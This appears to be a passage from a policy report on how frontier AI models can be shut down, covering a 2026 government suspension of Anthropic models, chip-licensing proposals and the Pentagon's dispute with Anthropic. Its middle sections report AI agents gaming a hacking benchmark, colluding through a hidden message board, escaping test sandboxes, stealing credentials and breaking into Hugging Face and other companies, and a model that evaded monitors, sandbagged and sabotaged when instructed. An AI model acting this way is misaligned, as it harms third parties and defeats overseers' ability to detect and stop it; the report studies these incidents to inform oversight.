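Anthropic announced the suspension about three and a half hours after the letter, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), assuming the copied status notices use Coordinated Universal Time. Amazon's cloud division announced 36 minutes later that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", in a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The reseller APIYI (2026) paused its supply about five hours after the letter. These are announcement times, and some customers may have lost access earlier or later.

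Users' experience depended on how they reached the model. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that running sessions failed and new requests fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. APIYI's customers got an error message instead. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded to use Fable 5. The loss also weakened American allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

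### What the government feared

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the bypass as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

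*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the opposing account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks says that the bypass gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, and that the government used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, customers who moved to Opus 4.8 kept the ability that had alarmed the government. However, Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding, and officials may have worried about what a better bypass would make possible, since the underlying model was exceptionally good at cyberattack without its safeguards.

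Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under-secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it and said the rules did not require them to.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on the Monday after the suspension. On 26 June, a second letter allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter also exempted the foreign employees of these partners and of Anthropic. So for two weeks, the order had kept the model from some of the people who might have helped to repair its safeguards, a danger Rozenshtein had pointed out at the start.

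Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials. The main change Anthropic announced was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and these went to Opus 4.8 instead.

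Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 19 days after the suspension. At first, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it without paying extra. This was due to end on 7 July, but Anthropic extended it twice, the second time to 19 July, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic extends Claude Fable 5 access to July 19 amid user backlash* (2026).

The case is good evidence that a willing developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide in an evening. It is much weaker evidence about red lines, because neither model had crossed a behavioural one. People had found a way to get forbidden help from Fable 5, but the model had not copied itself or attacked anyone on its own initiative. Anthropic also knew where its weights were and obeyed the order while disputing it. A model that had already spread to outside servers, as an agent might after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face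 a month later, would have been far harder to withdraw.

The order also wasn't triggered automatically, since officials chose to act against one company. Anthropic complained that treating every narrow bypass this way would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It says no developer can yet prevent all such bypasses. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

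It is unclear whether the government could lawfully do the same again. American export law covers the release of technology to foreigners, but the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights or source code. The department could argue that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of those answers. But the rules already exempt finished programs from the controls on releases to foreigners within the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

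### The cost to people who depend on the model

Fable 5 had been available for three days, so very few organisations could have come to rely on it. Most could go back to what they had used the week before. Anthropic gave no figure for the losses in its two statements, and any figure would be little help in estimating the losses from withdrawing a model that had been in use for a year.

Suppose a hospital uses such a model to draft letters and to sort patients' messages by urgency. If the model disappears overnight, the letters can wait, but a nurse would have to take over the sorting right away, and the hospital may have moved the nurses who could do it to other work. Similarly, a power company could manage without a model that writes maintenance reports, but might struggle without one that helps engineers find faults during a storm. The danger depends on whether people can still do the job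 at short notice.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights, even though CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes. Withdrawing an AI model would probably do less immediate damage, because customers' computers would still work, but that could change as companies hand more of their work to AI agents.

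Advance notice is the simplest way to reduce the disruption of withdrawing a model. With a week's warning, a hospital that relies on the model could rearrange its shifts, but an attacker using the model would also have another week. Notice therefore suits a fault that does harm slowly, such as a tendency to defame people, but not a model that is breaking into computers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, notice would come only after an order, too late for the hospital to prepare.

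A fallback model helps even when a model is withdrawn without notice. In June, Opus 4.8 did a great deal to limit the damage, and it was available because the order did not cover it. If the model itself had crossed a red line, an older version from the same developer might have the same fault, so critical customers would need a fallback from a different company. That company would also need spare capacity. If two developers each serve half the market and run their machines at 80% of capacity, either could take on only a quarter of the other's work. Someone would also have to arrange priority access for emergency services beforehand.

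Partial restriction would have been the best remedy in June. The order was partial on paper, since it applied only to foreigners, but it became a total shutdown because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. The narrower measures that followed were easier to carry out, because Anthropic could recognise the organisations on a short approved list and the classifier restricted one kind of task for everyone. If both measures had been ready on 12 June, most customers might have lost only some help with code. They took at least two weeks to agree and build, so a power to order partial restrictions will often be useless unless developers prepare them before an emergency.

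The U.S. House of Representatives bill only partly addresses this. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on which shutdown abilities companies must maintain. But an emergency order has to be proportionate only to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary could consider the hospital's patients when issuing such an order, but the bill does not require it, even though this is when it would matter most.

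Sudden shutdowns may also drive customers away. After the June order, Fortune (2026) suggested that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries. That would reduce the reach of any later American order, including one against a model that really had crossed a red line.

### Keeping or deleting the weights

Fable 5 could return on 1 July because Anthropic still had its weights. If the government had required deletion on 12 June, Anthropic could not have tested the disputed technique on the model again, and officials could not have reversed their decision. One of the best reasons to keep a withdrawn model's weights is that the order to withdraw it may be mistaken. Engineers also need the weights to test whether a repair works.

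The Kill Switch bill would require the model to be preserved, but it doesn't specify for how long or set a security standard for the stored file. The developer could also keep running the model in-house unless the order covered that too.

Anthropic has gone further for its ordinary retirements. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to study old models and bring them back, and it thinks it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own. It also has a safety reason. Some models have resisted shutdown or replacement in tests, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will make such behaviour less likely.

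Storing a model's weights costs little, but keeping the model available to the public is expensive, and the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic nevertheless made an exception by keeping Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use it, and developers can request access. Because a retired model can remain in use, a withdrawal order needs to require more than that a model be "retired".

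Deleting a model's weights would prevent state hackers from stealing them, or a company short of money from putting the model back into use, but only if every backup is deleted too and nobody else has a copy. A better arrangement for a dangerous model would be to encrypt the weights, store them offline, and divide the key between the company and a public authority, so that neither could run the model alone. Deletion makes sense later, when investigators have finished and the remaining risk of theft outweighs the value of anything they might still learn.

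### Chips with a renewable licence

None of these arrangements affects copies that other people hold. Some researchers propose controlling those copies through the chips that run them. Russell's signature lock would control which programs a chip may run. Under a 2024 proposal from researchers at the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, the chip itself would need regular permission to keep working.

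The chipmaker would build an identity number and a protected counter into each chip. A licensing body would send the owner a short, digitally signed file permitting that chip to run for, say, 30 days or a set number of operations. The chip would check the signature, count down, and stop or slow when the allowance ran out. The owner could load the file by hand, so the chip would not have to be online. To stop a stolen model, the licensing body would refuse to renew the licences of the chips running it.

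With 30-day licences, the stolen copy would keep running for an average of 15 days after the decision, and for 30 at worst. Palisade's test model copied itself through four countries in under three hours. Daily licences would stop the copy much sooner, but if the licensing body failed for a day, every licensed chip could stop, including those hospitals rely on.

The licensing body would also have to know which chips to stop. A licence identifies a chip, not the model running on it, so investigators would first have to trace the copy to a particular data centre. If the thief had rented part of a machine there, refusing the licence would also stop the other customers' work.

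Chip licensing could shut down a large stolen or open-weights model in a big data centre, even if its operator ignored a request to stop. It could not shut down a model running on chips sold before the scheme began, chips from a manufacturer outside it, or chips whose owner had disabled the counter. Small models would be the hardest to stop. A compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade's four-country demonstration, can run on a single high-end gaming card, and a scheme that licensed every gaming card would cover millions of households.

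The licensing body would gain great power over other countries, because it could switch off a foreign data centre in a trade dispute as easily as it could stop a dangerous model. Foreign buyers saw in June 2026 how an American order could cut off users everywhere, so they would have good reason to look for chips that don't need a licence.

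## What developers did when models broke into other systems

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 because of a government order. Later that summer, developers had to decide on their own whether to stop a model after it committed a forbidden act. The act was breaking into other computers, which Russell put on his list in 2023 and for which the case for immediate withdrawal is strongest. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other systems during tests of hacking ability. None of them announced that it would withdraw a released model.

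### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off safeguards that customers' versions have. It intended each agent to work alone in a sealed environment without direct internet access. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were probably impossible.

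In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the break-in to a research model that only a few employees used and that the company never planned to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist with hard problems and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part.

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied software. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

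On 8 July the agents reached the open internet. They collected login details that people had accidentally published, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on 41 servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

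Sol's part was smaller, but it would count as a break-in by itself. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one.

About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how ExploitGym was scored so that they could make cheating look legitimate. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI reported that a few agents refused to take part and that one called the intrusion "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. But according to Wijk and colleagues, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in.

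### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the attackers and informed law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to autonomous agents but does not name the model, because the company did not know whose it was. Hugging Face staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from Z.ai.

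OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were by then attacking the company's own research systems. The staff connected this activity to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended.

OpenAI had seen several earlier signals:

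| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another, reached the internet, and used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials | One team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the internal software service and scanned the research network | Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
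| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level intrusion, took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the responders correctly identified its source. They also found that agents were using the service as a message board, but the leaders who handled the failure on 5 July did not grasp the importance of that finding. OpenAI treated the failure mainly as a security flaw in the service. It fixed the flaw, told the supplier, and kept testing the research model that had helped exploit it. The company has since conceded that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

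### What OpenAI stopped

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it stopped the test and paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restarted these runs one by one under tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success) on its latest models intended for release.

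Russell's two rules would have required a different set of measures:

| Subject | What OpenAI did | What Russell's rules would have required |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Stopped it on 20 July and blocked further runs | Nothing, because the rules apply to AI systems |
| The research model | Stopped all training and use by 25 July; shut down a related version on 29 July | Immediate shutdown, with all copies and any programs it had left running |
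| GPT-5.6 Sol | Left it on sale | Immediate removal from the market, and possibly a fine |
| Training of future models | Paused some of it for two weeks and held back the largest run until 28 August | Nothing |
| Astra | Paused some work from 7 August; released the model on 3 September | Nothing as a penalty, since Astra had not taken part, but proof of safety before release |

Shutting down the research model took several days. OpenAI believed that it had stopped the whole family of models by 23 July, but then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. The agents had also left things behind, as Russell expected when he included "derived active artefacts" in his shutdown duty. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of programs the agents had started and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. Even under a legal duty to stop at once,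 OpenAI would still have had to find everything. The company is now building tools to find and halt all its tests of a given type.

OpenAI kept the research model's weights but encrypted them and put them in restricted storage, according to its running account of the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

Leaving Sol on sale was the clearest departure from Russell's market rule. OpenAI defends the decision by saying that customers never had the version that broke into Hugging Face. After the incident, the company built a test of how often models attack the computers around them. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the models had ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in its coding product, would have flagged many of the dangerous steps.

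This evidence supports restricting the unprotected version instead of withdrawing the product. But OpenAI built the test after the incident, so it could not have relied on the result when it first decided to keep Sol on sale. A hundredfold reduction also leaves some risk. If one run in ten attacked other computers without the safeguards, one in a thousand would still do so with them, although few customers set tasks like those in ExploitGym.

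Russell's rule would need to specify whether "the system" means the weights alone or the weights together with their safeguards. If it means the weights alone, the developer would have had to withdraw Sol. If it includes the safeguards, a developer could test a model without them, let it break into a company, and keep selling the version that has them.

A temporary withdrawal would probably have cost customers less than withdrawing an established model, because OpenAI had released Sol only that month.

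### Astra's pause and release

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection for the weights. In practice, therefore, its framework's instruction to "halt further development" allowed work to continue if it met the controls.

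According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two-week pause in reinforcement learning had ended by 18 August, but many Astra projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it carried out smaller ones to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. On 28 August, it restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra.

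Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient for release and at first limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

The evidence on break-ins came from tests in which OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in which testers tried to trick it into forbidden hacking, up from 59% for Sol.

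That is a large improvement, but a clean result cannot rule out rare attempts. Astra might also have recognised the trap, because OpenAI based it on the test that led to a famous incident.

More worryingly, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that it had instructed the model to do this, and that Astra broke fewer security restrictions overall. But monitoring is the company's second defence if a model's training fails, and it is less reliable for Astra than for Sol.

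OpenAI also had to decide which models counted as involved. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, took over part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI regards that model as separate from Astra because the later stages of its training differed. A withdrawal law would have to specify how closely related two models must be for a breach by one to affect the other.

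OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. Outsiders could examine the published results, but OpenAI chose the standard for release and decided that Astra met it.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

After the incident, OpenAI introduced a procedure that favours stopping when responders are unsure. As its August announcements describe it, the procedure works as follows:

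1. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
2. The investigators examine the agent's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern.
3. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, day or night.
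4. Unless those teams can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

"The activity" means the training run, test or other task that set off the alarm. The procedure covers training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all internal use of Astra with tools. It does not withdraw the model, delete its weights or stop unrelated runs, and it does not automatically affect the version on sale. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

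This is close to a deadline with a default, although people still have to carry out the pause and OpenAI can change its policy. The main improvement is that uncertainty now leads to a pause. On 27 June, responders had a real alert and decided the run could continue. Under the new procedure, they would have had to show that the alert was false to continue it.

Responders might still have persuaded themselves that a real attack was ordinary work. This is an easy mistake to make, because a model in a hacking test is supposed to look for weaknesses. Anthropic had a similar problem with training tasks that its automated monitors had flagged as faulty. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms and left the faulty tasks in use.

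The response could also come too late, because the two 30-minute periods could add up to an hour after the system first flags a concern. On 11 July, an agent posted stolen credentials on the message board only 26 minutes after secrets first leaked from a Hugging Face server. Pausing that agent's run after an hour would not have stopped the hundreds of others that could read the board.

The procedure therefore has to detect an earlier step. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company had already studied the incident and improved its detection of the same kinds of behaviour.

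OpenAI is also building a way to stop a test if nobody responds to the alert. It says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", but it has not said whether such a shutdown would stop one run or every copy of a model.

Some triggers already work without a human decision, but they act only on individual tasks. When Astra's monitor detects possible unauthorised behaviour in a customer's task, it stops the task. Users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding product may be able to review the action and continue, while a task that reaches the model through another company's software ends. Anthropic's new monitor for its own hacking tests blocks attempted escapes, ends the task and alerts a person.

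### What Anthropic and Meta did

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic found signs of unexpected internet access and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins at three organisations. A wider search in August found a fourth incident, from January.

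The first three had a simpler cause than the one at OpenAI. Irregular, an outside testing company, ran the environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no connection and that the exercise was a simulation. The models responded differently when they found evidence that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model's reasoning recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
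- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. By the end of August, the tests and most of the training had resumed with new monitoring. The company did not announce that it was withdrawing Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5, and some partners still had access to Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards.

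Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend. A month later, it also named two alignment problems: reasoning towards a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. If alignment was part of the cause, securing the test environment would not be enough to prevent similar incidents.

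Mythos 5's attempt to push malicious code during AISI's tests was part of a separate incident involving models from both companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported 19 unsanctioned actions during the tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two involving Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported that AISI contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

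Meta's case became public in early August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that a misconfiguration by Irregular had again given a model internet access, and that the model had then exploited a flaw in another company's service. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had promoted for coding and other long tasks. In its statement, Meta said it was investigating and would publish a report, but did not announce a pause in the model's use.

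Irregular denied that the model had escaped from a sealed environment or done anything sophisticated. In a letter to Meta's chief executive on 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester called the incident an "autonomous attack" and questioned the company's controls (Blunt Rochester (2026)). Both descriptions can be true. The open connection is relevant to whether the model could escape a secure environment, but not to whether it broke a ban on break-ins, because the company it entered had not given permission.

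### Did discretion work?

Supporters of developer discretion can point to how much the companies did without being ordered to. OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on the day it linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in, disclosed its role the next day, and delayed its largest training run by weeks. State laws arguably did not require a report. OpenAI later scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra before release, which suggests that its caution that summer was not purely a reaction to bad publicity.

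Anthropic's search is even better evidence for this view. The first two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. A rule requiring it to withdraw Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 would have given Anthropic a strong financial reason not to look.

Critics can answer that the developers acted responsibly only after the damage was done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's announcement, and its earliest known incident went undetected for about seven months.

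OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems raised the alert on 19 July, and investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. It is therefore slightly unfair to say that OpenAI acted only because an outsider noticed. OpenAI might well have discovered the break-in without Hugging Face's public disclosure, but not in time to prevent it.

OpenAI's decision to restart testing on 7 July is harder to defend, because it already knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service without permission. A rule requiring developers to pause and review models that break into any system, including the developer's own, could have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face without requiring OpenAI to withdraw Sol from customers. The warning on 5 July would not have triggered a ban that covered only other organisations' computers, although the agents' use of other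 people's credentials in May might have triggered it if anyone had recognised the breach.

Outside investigators did not examine why OpenAI let the tests continue, so the public explanation of the decision on 27 June comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand complete transcripts, but their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they wrote that they had noted every removal important to their conclusions.

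## Who should order a shutdown, and would developers obey?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each decided for themselves what to stop after their models broke into other organisations' systems. A law could instead give that decision to a security ministry, an independent regulator, a court or an international body. Whoever decides needs more than expertise and speed, because they could also stop a harmless model for bad reasons or let a dangerous one keep running.

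### Five possible deciders

| Who decides | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest: it has the weights, the records and the engineers | Minutes to hours | Poor: a stop costs it money | To its board and shareholders |
| Security ministry | Good on threats, uneven on models | Hours | From the developer, but not from the government of the day | To the legislature, often in secret |
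| Independent regulator | Good, if it can afford engineers | Days | Good, if politicians can't easily dismiss its members | Published decisions, open to appeal |
| Court | Low: it relies on each side's experts | Weeks to months | Strong | Public reasons, open to appeal |
| International body | Could draw on every member's experts | Months, unless states agree on a procedure beforehand | From any single state, less so from its most powerful members | Weak: it answers to governments |

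Only the developer and the ministry can act on the same night, and the ministry's government may be a customer for the model. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it directs agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a demand that systems have no "kill switches", with loss of the contract as the penalty.

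A developer that found a dangerous fault in such a model would have to ask the government before switching it off. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security might have to decide whether to stop a model that a cabinet colleague was using in a war.

European law also has a gap here. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

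### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Opponents of giving governments the power to order AI shutdowns fear that officials would use it to punish companies they dislike. Their best evidence is a dispute over two red lines on how people use AI, both similar to examples in the *Global Call*. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of which neither side contested.

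In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, which it thought Claude could not yet carry out reliably. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop both bans. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the bans, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

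At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Even agencies that Congress designed to be independent followed the president. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of whose members Trump had dismissed in 2025, refused a request to authorise Claude. The commission was choosing software for its own staff, so this doesn't prove that it would give in to the president in a safety case. But a new AI regulator would need stronger protection from presidential pressure than a founding law that calls it independent.

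### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. Pentagon rules required the risk assessment to come from the under-secretary for intelligence, but the memo was written by Emil Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. In the memo he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, yet two days after the date on it he emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal.

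The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. It later argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. Anthropic had given evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down the copies on military systems. This limits any shutdown law, because only the Pentagon and its contractors could have stopped those copies, even if Anthropic had been ordered to.

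The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and challenges under that law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

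The two laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case concerns "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system, while the law in the appeals case uses the looser word "manipulate". The appeals court's majority decided that manipulation requires no bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons did not matter. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this treats an openly stated contract term like sabotage. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, also thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

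Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, which is that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. An army does need to know that its tools will work, but the Pentagon could have removed that uncertainty by changing suppliers, which Lin agreed it was free to do, without barring its contractors from all business with Anthropic.

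On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court probably would, since it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling did not overturn Lin's, which concerned the other law. Constantin reports that the Pentagon had already shifted about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September.

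The Treasury and several other federal agencies stopped using Claude after Trump's order, but neither he nor Hegseth told Anthropic to stop offering it to the public, so the designation was not a shutdown. It does show officials using a security power against a company during a quarrel with it. When the same administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's models that June, it gave the company no specific details of its concern. Nothing public ties the export controls to the quarrel, but outsiders had little evidence to rule out a connection.

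### Separating safety from political pressure

The law in the California case already contained safeguards. Hegseth had to find in writing that milder measures would not work, and explain to Congress which ones he had considered. In his letters, he asserted that no milder measure was available but discussed none. Officials can easily satisfy a duty to give reasons with a stock sentence unless someone checks those reasons quickly. A shutdown order would be harder to abuse if it lapsed after a week unless an independent body had confirmed the evidence, because an official with no evidence could not keep it in force.

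American courts have moved at different speeds in this dispute. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, and Judge Lin suspended the designation challenged in her court in under three weeks. In April, the appeals court, which would also review orders under the Kill Switch bill, refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the needs of an army at war against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even on an expedited schedule, its final ruling came 200 days after the filing.

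Judges also lack the expertise to test a claim about a model. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", and she and Katsas suggested that its unpredictability helped to justify the Pentagon's concern (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). By that reasoning, courts would uphold almost any shutdown order, because every large language model is unpredictable. Lin, by contrast, concluded that Claude's opacity could not explain why officials had singled out Anthropic, because the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

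It is probably best to divide the power to order a shutdown. A ministry could order a stop of a few days on published grounds. A regulator with its own engineers would then decide whether to continue the stop, and a court would check that both had followed the law. The developer could still stop the model sooner.

The published grounds for a shutdown need careful wording so that they don't cover too much. The U.S. House bill, for example, counts it as lost control when a system behaves "contrary to the instruction of such developer or operator" in a high-stakes context. If an officer tells Claude to choose targets and it refuses, as Anthropic trained it to, a hostile Secretary could call the refusal a loss of control. Anthropic could reply that it intended the refusal, but the bill also covers instructions from an operator. An exception for refusals, other than a refusal to shut down, would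 prevent this.

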